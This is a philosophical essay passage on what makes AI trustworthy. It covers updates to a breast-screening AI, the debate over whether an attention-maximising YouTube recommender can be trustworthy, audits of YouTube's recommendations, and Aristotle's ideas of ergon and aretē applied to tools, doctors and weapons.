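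The AI will probably become more reliable as it learns from its mistakes, but that does nothing for the patient whose cancer it has already missed, and she is still owed an explanation. This is a good reason to think that reliability is not enough for a screening *programme*, but a weaker reason to think so about the software, which is the same in both.

### When the software changes

According to Hall, the MASAI trial used version 1.7.0 of the Transpara software. Manufacturers usually retrain medical AI as patients, scanners and treatments change, so a hospital that installs a later version needs to know whether the trial's results still apply to that version.

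Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats this as a question of identity, like the old puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every plank. He argues that an AI system remains the same if three things do: its technical function, such as detecting small fractures in X-rays; its "trustworthiness profile", the list of requirements it must meet, such as accuracy above 90 per cent; and its "trustworthiness level", a score for how well it meets them. In his simplest example, the level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if between 70 and 90 per cent, and 0 below that. A program's accuracy could then drop from 98 to 91 per cent and it would remain the same system, but after a drop from 91 to 89 per cent it would not.

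The theory also applies to copies. Ferrario imagines two hospitals that buy identical copies of a fracture detector. One retrains its copy often on varied, carefully chosen images, while the other retrains rarely and on poor data. After a while the first copy is much better, and by Ferrario's criteria the two are no longer the same system. A surgeon at the second hospital therefore couldn't reassure a patient by citing the first hospital's results, even if both copies still had the same product name.

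This gives a sensible verdict, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether an old track record still applies to an updated system. Someone would have to test the updated system to find out whether it is as trustworthy as before, and those tests would provide new evidence that makes the old record unnecessary. The hospital therefore can't skip the tests on the grounds that the new version is "the same system", because it needs the tests to establish that.

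An update can change a system in ways that matter without changing its score. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that people learn over time when to believe a system and where it tends to go wrong, and an update can make this knowledge out of date. Suppose a program finds 90 of every 100 cancers, and a radiologist has learned which kind of tumour it tends to miss. By looking hard for that kind, she catches 8 of the other 10. An update then changes which tumours the program misses but leaves its sensitivity at 90 per cent. She keeps looking for the old kind and now catches only 3 of the 10. Together they now find 93 cancers instead of 98, although the software is as reliable as before.

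Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" when users cannot say why an updated system gives a different answer from the old version for the same input. Announcing every change would overwhelm doctors with technical notes, but software that was never updated would perform worse as conditions changed. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that manufacturers set thresholds in advance and tell users about a change when it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system.

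The EU's AI Act has a coarser test. Ferrario (2026) explains in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that a high-risk system counts as new, and needs a new assessment, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Updates that the provider planned and documented beforehand don't count.

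Ferrario describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system nightly for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness to older patients, and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. But many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment, and some no longer trust it. By Ferrario's criteria, the clinicians are probably right unless the provider had planned for these changes, because the list of requirements has changed.

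For breast screening, the evidence will always lag behind the software. Researchers have to wait up to two years after a mammogram to count the interval cancers, so a trial like MASAI can report only on a version at least that old. If a woman screened today depends on a newer version, she has to rely on quicker tests and on the judgement of whoever decided the update was safe to install.

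## A video recommender that is good at keeping people watching

Hospitals and patients both want a cancer detector to find tumours, but a video platform and its viewers may want different things from the program that suggests what to watch next. YouTube says its program, which it calls a recommender system, accounted for about 70 per cent of viewing time in 2018. Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues explain in *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition* that YouTube sells advertisements, so it gains when people finish a video and let the next one start. It therefore built the recommender mainly to pick videos that people are likely to finish.

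In 2023 the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup each used video recommenders as a counterexample to Simion and Kelp's view that a trustworthy machine is one disposed to meet the obligations that come from its functions. Suppose a recommender keeps people watching as reliably as any machine could, partly by offering them films claiming that NASA faked the moon landing. It fulfills its function, but it seems untrustworthy.

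### Carter's dilemma

Carter's argument depends on a distinction between *representational* functions and other functions. A cancer detector has a representational function because its job is to get something right about the world, namely whether an image shows a tumour. A recommender has the practical job of keeping people watching, and it can succeed whether or not the videos are true. Many AI systems are like the recommender in this respect, and Carter's other examples include AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program whose job is to write useful code.

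Simion and Kelp have to decide which functions create the obligations that matter for trustworthiness. If only representational functions do, the harmful recommender has no relevant obligations and cannot qualify as trustworthy, which seems right. But AlphaCode cannot qualify either, however good its code is. The account would then put a good coding assistant in the same class as a recommender that spreads conspiracy theories, and it would be no use for judging the trustworthiness of a large part of AI.

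If every function instead creates such obligations, AlphaCode can be trustworthy, but so can the recommender. If its function is to keep people watching and it does so perfectly, it is maximally trustworthy, whatever it shows them. Carter thinks this result is plainly wrong.

Nyrup argues that we can't solve this problem by counting avoiding harm as one of a recommender's functions. Some designers never intended their systems to avoid harm, so this isn't always a design function. It would be an etiological function if recommenders had survived partly because people found them harmless, but it is far from clear that they did.

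Adding the function can even make the verdict worse. Nyrup imagines two recommenders that both hold attention well. The designers of the first also wanted it to reduce political polarisation, which it does only slightly, while the designers of the second wanted it only to hold attention. The second comes out as more trustworthy because it succeeds at its only function, whereas the first falls short at one of its two. Yet any success in reducing polarisation ought to count in a recommender's favour.

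### A trustworthy gang member

Kelp and Simion accept the conclusion that Carter thinks they must avoid. Their account is mainly about trustworthiness for a given task, and they think it "entirely as it should be" that a perfect recommender is maximally trustworthy at keeping people watching. It is not trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theorising or doing the morally right thing. Neither is its function, so it has no obligation to do either that it could be disposed to meet.

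People also call things trustworthy without naming a task, and it sounds worse to call the harmful recommender a trustworthy AI. Kelp and Simion respond by appealing to trustworthiness *as* something, the sense in which George may be a trustworthy babysitter. Someone can also be trustworthy as a gang member. If the boss orders a killing, a member's readiness to carry it out swiftly counts towards this, although murder is much worse than promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion think the same is true of AI systems.

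On this view, morality still matters to what people do with the machine. If a recommender promotes conspiracy theories, that is a reason to use it cautiously, modify it or stop using it. But Kelp and Simion insist that promoting conspiracy theories has no bearing on how trustworthy the recommender is.

This reply is consistent, and it avoids widening a machine's function after seeing what the machine has done, but it may not help a viewer. Someone with back pain who has watched a few videos about it might ask a friend whether to trust what YouTube suggests next. "Yes, it's excellent at keeping people watching" would be a strange answer, and the viewer might reasonably hear it as a warning. The viewer wants to know whether the suggested videos are likely to be accurate, or at least worth the time.

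Kelp and Simion can answer that the recommender isn't trustworthy to suggest accurate videos. But they would have to say the same about any recommender whose only function is to hold attention. Suppose two such recommenders hold attention equally well, but one regularly suggests videos about fake cures and the other never does. On the obligation account, neither is trustworthy to suggest accurate videos, because neither has that function. Yet the viewer with back pain has an excellent reason to prefer the one that leaves out the fake cures.

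These two recommenders come close to the pair that would refute the sufficiency claim, since they have the same function and are equally reliable at it, but differ in whether a viewer should trust their suggestions. A defender of the obligation account can describe the difference as a reason to *use* one rather than the other. The distinction between use and trust is clear for a kitchen knife, which may be excellent and still be unsuitable for a toddler. It is less clear for a recommender, because viewers mostly trust it by letting the next video play without thinking about it. If trust is the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes, a reason to use the recommender with caution is also a reason not to trust it.

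The gang member example is convincing because we naturally see it from the perspective of the boss, who depends on the killing being done. With the recommender, the platform is in the boss's position. It depends on the recommender to fill advertising slots and may well find it trustworthy. Viewers depend on the recommender for something else. Like a military drone, the recommender may deserve one side's trust and not the other's, but unlike the drone, it is relied on by both sides.

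It is also unclear what a recommender must do to be trustworthy. When a neighbour recommends a plumber, we assume the neighbour thinks the plumber is good, and we would feel cheated to learn of a commission. If YouTube's system belongs with neighbours, critics and librarians, it ought to suggest things worth watching. It only has to hold attention if it belongs with slot machines and cliffhangers. We have to decide which kind of thing the system is before we can use the obligation account to judge it. The same difficulty arose over whether a program was a faulty cancer detector or a good detector of rare tumours.

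*Designed to Seduce* (2021) gives a further reason for doubting that morality applies only to how people use a recommender. It uses YouTube's system to argue against the thesis that technology is value-neutral, and holds that artefacts can influence what people come to value. A knife doesn't influence what a cook decides to cut, but a recommender is designed to influence what people decide to watch. Telling viewers to use it carefully therefore puts the burden on the judgement it is meant to influence. Kelp and Simion's other suggestion, that someone should modify the machine, seems better because it puts the burden on the company.

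### Norms from social practices

Nyrup agrees that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but he gives a different account of where a machine's obligations come from. He regards AI systems as participants in social practices, such as medical diagnosis. These practices are learned patterns of behaviour that let people coordinate and hold each other to account. A system's obligations come from the norms that *should* govern its role in the practice. As a first approximation, these are the norms that would best allow the practice to achieve its overall social function.

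A diagnosis, for example, helps patients decide whether to consent to treatment and how to plan their lives, so somebody has to be able to explain it to them. A program that can't explain its results may be acceptable as long as doctors understand the case well enough to explain the diagnosis themselves. Nyrup says that if doctors leave so much of the thinking to the program that they can no longer do this, the program acquires an obligation to explain. The same software might therefore meet its obligations in one hospital but not in another.

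Kelp and Simion doubt that this helps with the recommender. They describe its social function as recommending watchable content, which it may do perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. Nyrup accepts that some practices serve unjust ends, and suggests one might define a social practice as something that benefits everyone or lets people hold each other appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that, under this definition, what happens between YouTube and its viewers may not be a social practice, in which case it would give the recommender no obligations.

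This criticism assumes that recommending videos on YouTube is a practice of its own, but it could instead be part of the much older practice of selecting news for the public. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that almost half of US adults get news from the site. Newspaper editors have long chosen which news to put in front of the public, under norms that forbid passing off known falsehoods as fact, and the recommender now makes some of those choices. If we describe the practice this way, Nyrup gets the verdict he wants. Someone who thinks of YouTube as light entertainment would get a different one, so the result depends heavily on how we describe the practice.

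Perhaps AI systems are subject to moral norms because they play human-like roles. Kelp and Simion object that machines have replaced people throughout manufacturing, and that applying moral norms to those machines is implausible. It would be odd to say that a welding robot had moral duties. But if a machine's "obligations" are only standards for working well, they include a rule that the robot must stop when someone reaches into its path. That rule has a moral source, as a toaster's safety requirements do. Kelp and Simion would need a further reason to accept standards that come from a machine's history but exclude those that come from morality.

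### What the word "trustworthy" is for

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, ask why we need the term "trustworthy AI". Like Nickel, Franssen and Kroes, they think it is useless for current AI if trustworthiness requires goodwill, and redundant if it means only reliability. They look for a use for it in the guidelines of the EU's expert group, whose seven requirements put four principles into practice: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Since reliability is only part of what the guidelines require, they conclude that "trustworthy AI" should refer to both reliability and the value-laden choices people make when they design and use a system.

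They treat trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a common core. In one of their examples, a person climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie could get distracted, but has a moral obligation not to let go on purpose, which gives the climber some assurance beyond Jessie's record of holding ladders. With AI, fairness, transparency and human oversight are supposed to provide the corresponding assurance.

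The harmful recommender fails this test. It spreads falsehoods that can hurt people, and if it keeps them watching longer than they would choose on reflection, it shows little respect for their autonomy. But the proposal is less powerful as an argument against the sufficiency claim. Zanotti and colleagues recommend a meaning for "trustworthy" that includes ethics, which makes reliability insufficient by definition. They recommend it because regulators find such a notion useful. That may be true, but it may not persuade someone who defends the sufficiency claim and has no need for such a notion.

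Their main example is also easier for a defender of the sufficiency claim to handle than the recommender. They point out that some programs for detecting skin cancer have performed significantly worse on dark skin. The defender can measure such a program's sensitivity separately for each skin tone and call it unreliable for some patients. But the recommender may hold everyone's attention equally well, in which case measuring its performance group by group would not show it to be unreliable.

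Zanotti and colleagues reserve a special notion of trust for AI systems, excluding lifts and thermostats, because AI systems often work without human guidance, in ways that are hard to inspect and in settings where mistakes are serious. This boundary seems to be in the wrong place. The television that reports what its owners watch makes no important decisions for anyone, yet the ethical objection to it is still an objection to trusting it.

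### Competence, moral facts and public evidence

Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, base their account of trustworthy AI on trust in institutions. They want an account that doesn't require a machine to be a full moral agent and doesn't reduce trustworthiness to reliability. On their view, an AI system is part of a larger institutional setting, and a trustworthy system is competent at its task, responsive to the morally important facts about the setting in which people use it, and publicly provides evidence of both.

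By these conditions, the harmful recommender is competent but unresponsive, since it would suggest a fake cure to a sick person as readily as to a bored one. But Purves and colleagues argue that a system can be trustworthy or untrustworthy only if it informs decisions about whether an individual qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment, such as a loan. A program that picks videos therefore probably falls outside their account. One could argue that the recommender decides which video makers qualify for an audience, but that would make it a candidate for the makers' trust, and the original worry was about the viewers.

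The condition about public evidence would be attractive even without this limit, because a viewer sees only their own recommendations and can't know how often the system suggests fake cures to other people. But people seem to need evidence in order to trust *well*, and a thing can deserve trust without it. Kelp and Simion mention a completely trustworthy person whom a joker has surrounded with misleading evidence of untrustworthiness. Nobody who saw that evidence ought to trust the person, who is still trustworthy. Similarly, a recommender that suggested only sound videos would deserve trust even if its company published nothing, leaving viewers without good grounds to trust it.

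### What audits of YouTube have found

YouTube's system is proprietary, so researchers mostly study it from outside, using programs that follow its suggestions and record where they lead. Alfano, Carter and colleagues ran one of the first systematic audits in August and September 2019. They chose six topics and searched for five terms on each. For every search, their program took the top five results, then the top five recommendations from each of those, and continued to a depth of five. This gave 3,905 videos per search and 117,150 in all, including many repeats. Three people then rated the 100 most-recommended videos on each topic.

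Of the still-available videos on "gurus" such as Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro, 47.5 per cent contained conspiratorial claims, compared with 11.5 per cent for natural foods and 3.0 per cent for tiny houses. Alfano and colleagues had no neutral baseline, and they left open whether real viewers follow these paths. They also defined conspiratorial claims broadly. A video counted as mildly conspiratorial if it claimed that powerful forces influence or try to influence its topic, and such claims are sometimes true.

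Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, followed the system for longer. From October 2018 to February 2020, they collected more than 8 million recommendations starting from over 1,000 news and information channels, and used a text classifier to estimate how many were conspiratorial. The share peaked at almost 10 per cent in late 2018. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" and harmful content, and by early June the share had briefly fallen to 3 per cent before rising again. Weighted by the popularity of the videos that led to them, conspiratorial recommendations ended up only about 40 per cent less common than at the time of the announcement. The researchers did not include personalised recommendations.

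To account for viewing history, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated viewers, or "sock puppets", in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each watched 30 seconds of 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum, then followed the "up next" suggestions. Videos from channels listed as problematic made up 1.2 per cent of suggestions at the first step and 2.5 per cent at the tenth. The average political slant of the videos hardly changed.

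Those percentages are small, but 36.1 per cent of the sock puppets came across at least one problematic channel. Small chances add up over an evening, as they did with the pistol's misfires. If one suggestion in 50 were problematic, independently of the others, a viewer who followed 20 suggestions would have a 33 per cent chance of seeing at least one problematic video (1 − 0.98^20). However, besides conspiracy theories, the lists include categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so a channel counted as problematic doesn't necessarily spread falsehoods.

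The audits disagree about which way the system pushes people. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a bias to the right. In *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) also used simulated viewers from far left to far right, but found a bias to the left. Chouaki and colleagues cite that study as evidence that recommendations can draw people away from extreme content. In *It is just a flu*, Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) found pseudoscientific videos more often among search results than among recommendations, so some of what people see depends on what they search for.

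Unlike real people, sock puppets accept every suggestion. Haroon and colleagues mention a study of actual browsing that found little evidence that the recommender drives attention to radical content. They expect any harm to fall mostly on people who are already susceptible. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes an experiment in which participants chose up to five videos from suggestions that either mostly shared the slant of the last video or were evenly balanced. The effects on polarization were limited, but a single session can't show what years of viewing would do.

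The 2026 audit by Chouaki and colleagues tested whether the news articles people read elsewhere on the web affect YouTube's suggestions. Some of its 100 simulated users visited articles that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation. In a browser that allowed tracking, YouTube's suggestions then became slightly more similar in wording and meaning to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale from −1 to 1. The audit found no such increase in a browser that blocks trackers. The results are preliminary, and a video debunking a false claim might also score as similar to it.

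This makes YouTube a weaker example than it looked in 2019. Conspiracy videos seem to be a small share of what the system recommends, and there is little evidence that it converts ordinary viewers. Carter's dilemma still holds, because it only requires that a recommender could hold attention perfectly while spreading falsehoods. But the real system probably no longer fits his description of its function. YouTube told its critics that viewing time was not the only factor in its recommendations, and since 2019 the company has also wanted the system to avoid recommending certain videos.

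YouTube's recommender therefore resembles the public-spirited one in Nyrup's comparison, which gained a good aim and achieved it only in part. On the obligation account, the change might seem to have made it less trustworthy. Kelp and Simion could reply that, judged task by task, it may be as trustworthy as ever to keep people watching and is now somewhat trustworthy to avoid harmful videos, a task it didn't have before. That describes the change sensibly, but a sick viewer in 2018 already had reason to care how often the system suggested fake cures, before YouTube had given it the job of avoiding them.

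## Aristotle on the work of a knife, an eye and a craftsman

A recommender can be excellent at holding attention without doing what viewers need from it. Plato and Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BC, called the work that belongs to a particular kind of thing its *ergon*, and the excellence that makes it do that work well its *aretē*. Neither asked whether a reliable tool deserves trust, but their ideas suggest that perhaps a tool deserves trust when it does its own work well, and that performing consistently is not enough.

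### The pruning knife

Plato introduces ergon, or work, in *Republic* during an argument about whether a just life is better than an unjust one. Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, thinks the unjust life is better. In reply, Socrates proposes that a thing's ergon is whatever people can do only with it, or best with it. People can see only with their eyes, so seeing is the work of the eyes. They could trim a vine with a dagger or an ordinary knife, but a pruning knife does it best, so trimming vines is the work of a pruning knife.

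Socrates adds that whatever has a work (ergon) also has an excellence (aretē) that makes it do that work well, and a corresponding defect that makes it do the work badly. He then argues that the soul's work includes deliberating, ruling and living, that its excellence is justice, and that just people therefore live well and are happy. The last step looks doubtful, because "living well" can mean either living rightly or being happy. The earlier points about tools and organs don't depend on that step.

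Plato's definition compares each tool with its rivals, which has an odd consequence. If someone invented secateurs that trimmed vines better than a pruning knife, trimming vines would no longer be the knife's ergon, even though the knife would cut as well as ever.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses ergon (work or function) to determine what the best human life is. A lyre player and a good lyre player have the same ergon, he says, but the good one does it well. He thinks the human ergon is a life guided by reason, so the human good is to live such a life with excellence. One swallow does not make a summer, he adds, so this has to last for "a complete life".

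Aristotle later describes aretē more generally as what puts a thing in good condition and makes it do its work well. The aretē of an eye makes the eye good and lets us see well. The aretē of a horse makes it good at running, carrying its rider and standing firm when the enemy attacks.

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle imagines an axe as a living thing. Its soul would be what makes it an axe, roughly its power to chop. Without that power it would be an axe only in name, just as a statue's eye is an eye only in name. *Virtue in the Machine* (Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati, 2025) cites the passage for the view that an axe's ergon, or work, is to cut well. But the passage is mainly about what something needs to be an axe at all. A blunt axe that can still chop a little is an axe, though a bad one.

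### Function, work or achievement

The Greek word *ergon* links these passages, but English readers may not notice because translators render it differently. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, W. D. Ross translates it as "products" on the first page, "function" in the argument about human life, and "work" in the passage about the eye. In Plato's *Republic*, Benjamin Jowett translates it as "end", so his Socrates asks about the end of a pruning-hook.

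Translators differ partly because ergon can mean either an activity or a product. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, which most scholars think is earlier than the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the ergon of housebuilding is a house, not the activity of building, and that the ergon of medicine is health, not healing. But the ergon of sight is seeing, which doesn't produce anything further.

"Function" is a good translation of ergon for the eye but a poor one for a sculptor, since nobody would call a statue the sculptor's function. "Work" can mean both the activity of carving and the statue, but it isn't a perfect match either. In *The Semantics of Ancient Greek Nominal Ἔργον*, Wolfsdorf (2021) finds six meanings of the English noun "work" and at least four of ergon, and they overlap only partly. In one of its main senses, "work" means laborious activity with a goal, and a healthy eye doesn't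 labour to see. When English speakers call an object "a work", they usually mean a work of art, so it would be strange, as Wolfsdorf points out, to say of a box of wingnuts, "These works are cheap, but durable."

Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, thinks that translators who choose "function" have misunderstood Aristotle's argument about human life. They usually take a thing's ergon to be its proper activity, which would make shoemaking a shoemaker's ergon. Baker argues that Aristotle had a single concept of ergon, which picks out an activity for some things and a product for others. He compares it with the concept of a limit, which has the same meaning even though a plane's limit is a line and a line's limit is a point. In Baker's view, a thing's ergon is the end for which it exists as the kind of thing it is. He therefore suggests thinking of it as what the thing achieves, because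 a sculptor can achieve a statue and a flute player a performance.

Baker uses a distinction from Aristotle's *Metaphysics* to decide whether an ergon is an activity or a product. Someone who is building a house has not yet built it, and has a reason to stop once it is finished, whereas living and seeing are complete while they are going on. If a thing's proper activity is incomplete in the way building is, its ergon is the product that results.

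Baker's strongest evidence is the purpose of the argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle wants to find the best thing a human being can achieve, and he begins with flute players and sculptors. He has already said that when an activity leads to a further product, the product is better. The best thing a sculptor can achieve is therefore a sculpture. If a sculptor's ergon were the activity of sculpting, the comparison would lead Aristotle to the wrong thing. The two surviving ancient commentaries on the argument also support Baker. The earlier one, probably by Aspasius in the second century AD, gives a shoe as the ergon of shoemaking.

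The philosopher Monte Johnson says in an introductory video that the ergon of an architect is to build houses, a view Baker rejects. In *Aristotle, Hesiod, and the Human Ergon*, Baker (2026) still finds no consensus on how to interpret Aristotle's argument that human beings have an ergon.

Baker's reading is useful for thinking about trust because people often depend on a result more than on an activity. In an early work, the *Protrepticus*, Aristotle says that if something can achieve several things, its ergon is the best of them. For a doctor this is health, and for a sea captain it is safety. Passengers depend on the captain for safety, so elegant steering isn't enough if the ship hits the rocks.

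On the same reading, a gardener should judge a pruning knife by the vine it trims. Someone who is cutting a branch has not yet cut it, so by Baker's test the knife's ergon should be the trimmed vine.

Results can mislead, though, when they depend on more than the worker. Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that the ergon of medicine is to bring people as close to health as possible, not simply to make them healthy. A doctor can therefore give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover. This doesn't refute Baker, since bringing a patient as close to health as possible is also an achievement, but a record of recoveries may be a poor measure of that achievement.

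### How quality differs from reliability

A dull pruning knife crushes branches instead of slicing them. If its required function is to get branches off the vine, it may succeed 999 times in 1,000. But it is a bad pruning knife, because it leaves ragged wounds that heal slowly. A gardener who can accurately predict this damage would still be right to want another knife.

The opposite can happen with a brilliant but erratic craftsman. Suppose experienced cooks score two potters' pots out of 10 for how well the pots hold heat and pour. One potter's pots always score 6. Four out of five of the other's pots score 10, and the rest score 2. The table gives the chance that each potter's next pot will meet each of three standards.

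| Minimum score | Steady potter | Erratic potter |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |
| 9 | 0% | 80% |

The steady potter is more reliable if a score of 5 is enough, but the erratic potter is more reliable if a pot has to score 9. We therefore can't say which potter is more reliable until someone sets the standard. A canteen that needs 200 usable bowls by Friday should probably hire the steady potter, while a collector who can reject the failures would prefer the erratic one.

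A defender of the sufficiency claim can therefore argue that quality is just reliability at a stricter standard. The mathematics partly supports this. If we know a potter's chance of scoring at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10, we can work out how likely each exact score is. The sum of those ten chances is the average score, which is 6 for the steady potter (6 × 1) and 8.4 for the erratic one (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.8).

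But these probabilities are based on scores already given, so they don't explain why a pot that pours cleanly should score higher than one that dribbles. It should score higher because holding and pouring are what pots are for, their ergon. Kelp and Simion get their standard from the history of a kind of thing, whereas Plato suggests asking the people who use it. Later in the *Republic*, Socrates says that a flute player knows which flutes play well and should tell the flute maker what to make. A cook can judge a pot in the same way without knowing the history of pottery.

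Quality and reliability can also seem to differ because people work in different conditions. Suppose one surgeon takes only very sick patients and saves 65 out of 100, when an average surgeon would save 50. Another takes healthier patients and saves 95 out of 100, the same number as an average surgeon would. The first surgeon has a lower success rate but does better work. Reliability theory can handle this case because a reliability figure applies only to stated conditions. The surgeons' figures would be comparable if both had treated the same kind of patient.

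For Aristotle, aretē is a lasting state, so a single good performance doesn't prove that someone has it. He points out that a person can write something grammatical by chance or at someone else's suggestion without being a grammarian. He also says a war horse must stand firm under attack, so a horse that gallops superbly but bolts in one battle out of five lacks the full aretē of a horse. The erratic potter may fall short in a similar way. A thing that has aretē must therefore be fairly reliable at doing good work, but a thing can be reliable without having aretē, as a dull knife is.

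### From quality to trust

Although neither philosopher drew any conclusion about trusting tools, their ideas can support an argument like this:

1. A pruning knife has an ergon, which is to trim vines.
2. Its aretē, which includes a sharp blade of the right shape, makes it do that work well.
3. A gardener depends on the knife for that work.
4. If someone depends on a thing for its ergon, the thing deserves their trust for that work when it has the aretē that makes it do the work well.
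5. So the knife deserves the gardener's trust for trimming vines when it has its aretē.

The argument doesn't depend on goodwill, promises or betrayal. A dull knife doesn't meet its standard, however predictable the knife is, and the maker can't change that by writing an undemanding specification. This is an advantage over the simplest version of the claim that reliable performance is enough, under which any function someone specifies counts.

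The ancient texts support the first two premises fairly well. Plato himself discusses the pruning knife, and in the *Eudemian Ethics* Aristotle says that a cloak, a ship and a house each have an aretē. Johnson's modern examples fit the same pattern. A saw is for cutting, so its excellence is sharpness, and a house is for protection, so its excellence is stability and security. The *Nicomachean Ethics* gives weaker support. Baker thinks its principle about ergon probably applies only to things that can act with reason, which would exclude artefacts.

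The third premise limits the conclusion to the work people depend on the thing for. A gardener who uses the knife to open paint tins depends on it for something else, so the argument does not apply. The obligation account had the same problem with the imaginary mammography program that turned out to be good at spotting heart disease.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful because it is the only one that mentions trust, and neither Plato nor Aristotle states it. It moves from what makes a thing good of its kind to what makes it deserve someone's trust. Critics have accused Aristotle of a similar jump from what makes someone a good human being to what is good *for* that person. In *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics*, Lee argues that Aristotle avoids this alleged fallacy in the *Eudemian Ethics* because his argument there does not rely on a human ergon.

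The gardener wants a well-trimmed vine, and a good pruning knife trims vines well. The fourth premise seems plausible here because what the gardener wants is nearly the same as what makes the knife good. A better test would be something whose excellence could be used against the person who depends on it.

### When skill is not enough

Aristotle's own distinction between crafts and virtues supports applying the argument to knives but not to people. He says the products of a craft have their goodness in themselves, so it is enough that they have certain qualities. To act justly, however, a person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and do it from "a firm and unchangeable character". A merchant who charges fair prices only while an inspector is watching does not act justly, even though a just person would charge the same prices.

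If Aristotle is right, a shoe or a toaster is no worse because its maker despised the people who would buy it. But his point is about what makes things good, and it would take a further argument to show that whatever is good of its kind deserves trust.

The distinction also explains why trusting a shoemaker is harder than trusting a shoe. A customer can try on a finished pair and examine the stitching, but someone who orders a pair for next winter can't, and has to depend on the shoemaker to use good leather when the price of leather goes up. If ergon can be a product, as Baker argues, good work can sometimes reduce the need for trust, because people can check it before they depend on it. This isn't possible with a sea captain's work, since passengers have to board the ship before it can arrive safely.

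In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle explains why skill alone doesn't settle whether a person will do good work. A hot object can only heat things, but medicine can produce either health or disease. Medical knowledge is mainly about health, but anyone who understands health also knows what its absence is and how to cause it. Aristotle says the doctor's desire or choice must decide between the two. Socrates had already embarrassed the person he was talking to with a similar argument in the *Republic*. If the best person to guard money is also the best at stealing it, he says, then a just man who is good at guarding money must be a kind of thief.

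So the fourth premise fails for doctors if aretē means only skill, because an excellent doctor also has the skill to make a poisoning look like a natural death. A poisoner doesn't seem to be doing a doctor's work at all, since the ergon of a doctor is health. But the patient wants to know whether the doctor will choose to heal, and a doctor can have the skill to heal without choosing to use it that way.

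Later in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that in a craft, someone who goes wrong on purpose is better than someone who does so by accident, whereas in virtue it is worse. A musician who plays a wrong note as a joke may still be a fine musician, but a person who cheats a friend on purpose is acting unjustly. Trust in a doctor seems closer to the case of virtue, since most patients would much rather have a doctor who occasionally made an honest mistake than one who occasionally harmed a patient on purpose, even if both harmed the same number of patients.

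A knife can't choose what it cuts. It cuts a vine or a thumb equally well, and the person holding it decides which. The gardener therefore only needs to worry about who else might pick it up.

Aristotle comes closest to a theory of trust in the *Rhetoric*, where he asks why audiences believe speakers apart from any proof they offer. His three reasons are good sense, virtue and goodwill. Speakers without good sense give bad advice because they are mistaken. Those without virtue may know the truth but not say it. Those without goodwill may be sensible and honest but still fail to recommend what they know is best for their listeners.

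Aristotle's theory explains why audiences *do* believe speakers, and a clever fraud can fake all three qualities. But it also gives listeners good reason to care whether the qualities are real, because a speaker who lacks them is likely to give bad advice. A brilliant speech is therefore not enough to make a speaker trustworthy, and if the work of a speaker is to persuade people, one who does it superbly may be the very one an audience should be wary of. Aristotle's idea of goodwill resembles Baier's, although he treats it as only one of three conditions.

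It is hard to say how much of this applies to artefacts that give people information. A map can have the same three faults as advice. The mapmaker may not have known that a bridge had collapsed, may have taken a bribe to draw a road to someone's inn, or may not have cared enough about travellers to include the free ford beside a toll bridge. But each fault is visible in the map, at least to someone who knows the country. If a map's work is to help travellers find their way, each of these maps is bad at its work. The mapmaker's goodwill then seems to matter only as the toaster designer's did, as a cause and a sign of a good product.

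Aristotle's texts are compatible with the argument that a simple tool's quality is reason to trust it, but they suggest that trusting doctors, merchants and speakers also requires some assurance about their character.

### Can a weapon have aretē?

The argument also seems to apply to weapons. A sword's work is presumably to wound and kill. A keen edge and good balance make it do this well, and a soldier depends on it, so a good sword deserves the soldier's trust. Many people could accept this about a sword that defends a city. But the purpose of the fighting plays no part in the argument, so the same conclusion would follow if the soldier used the sword to murder prisoners. By the same reasoning, a cluster shell that scattered its bomblets perfectly would deserve trust, if scattering bomblets is its work.

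Aristotle's examples strengthen this objection. The good horse that stands firm against the enemy is military equipment, and he doesn't ask whether its rider is fighting a just war. In the *Metaphysics* he remarks that people speak of "a good thief", meaning one who lacks nothing that a thief needs. He seems to think this extends the word "good" to bad things, but it shows that a kind of excellence can exist without a good purpose. The good thief is also much like Kelp and Simion's trustworthy gang member.

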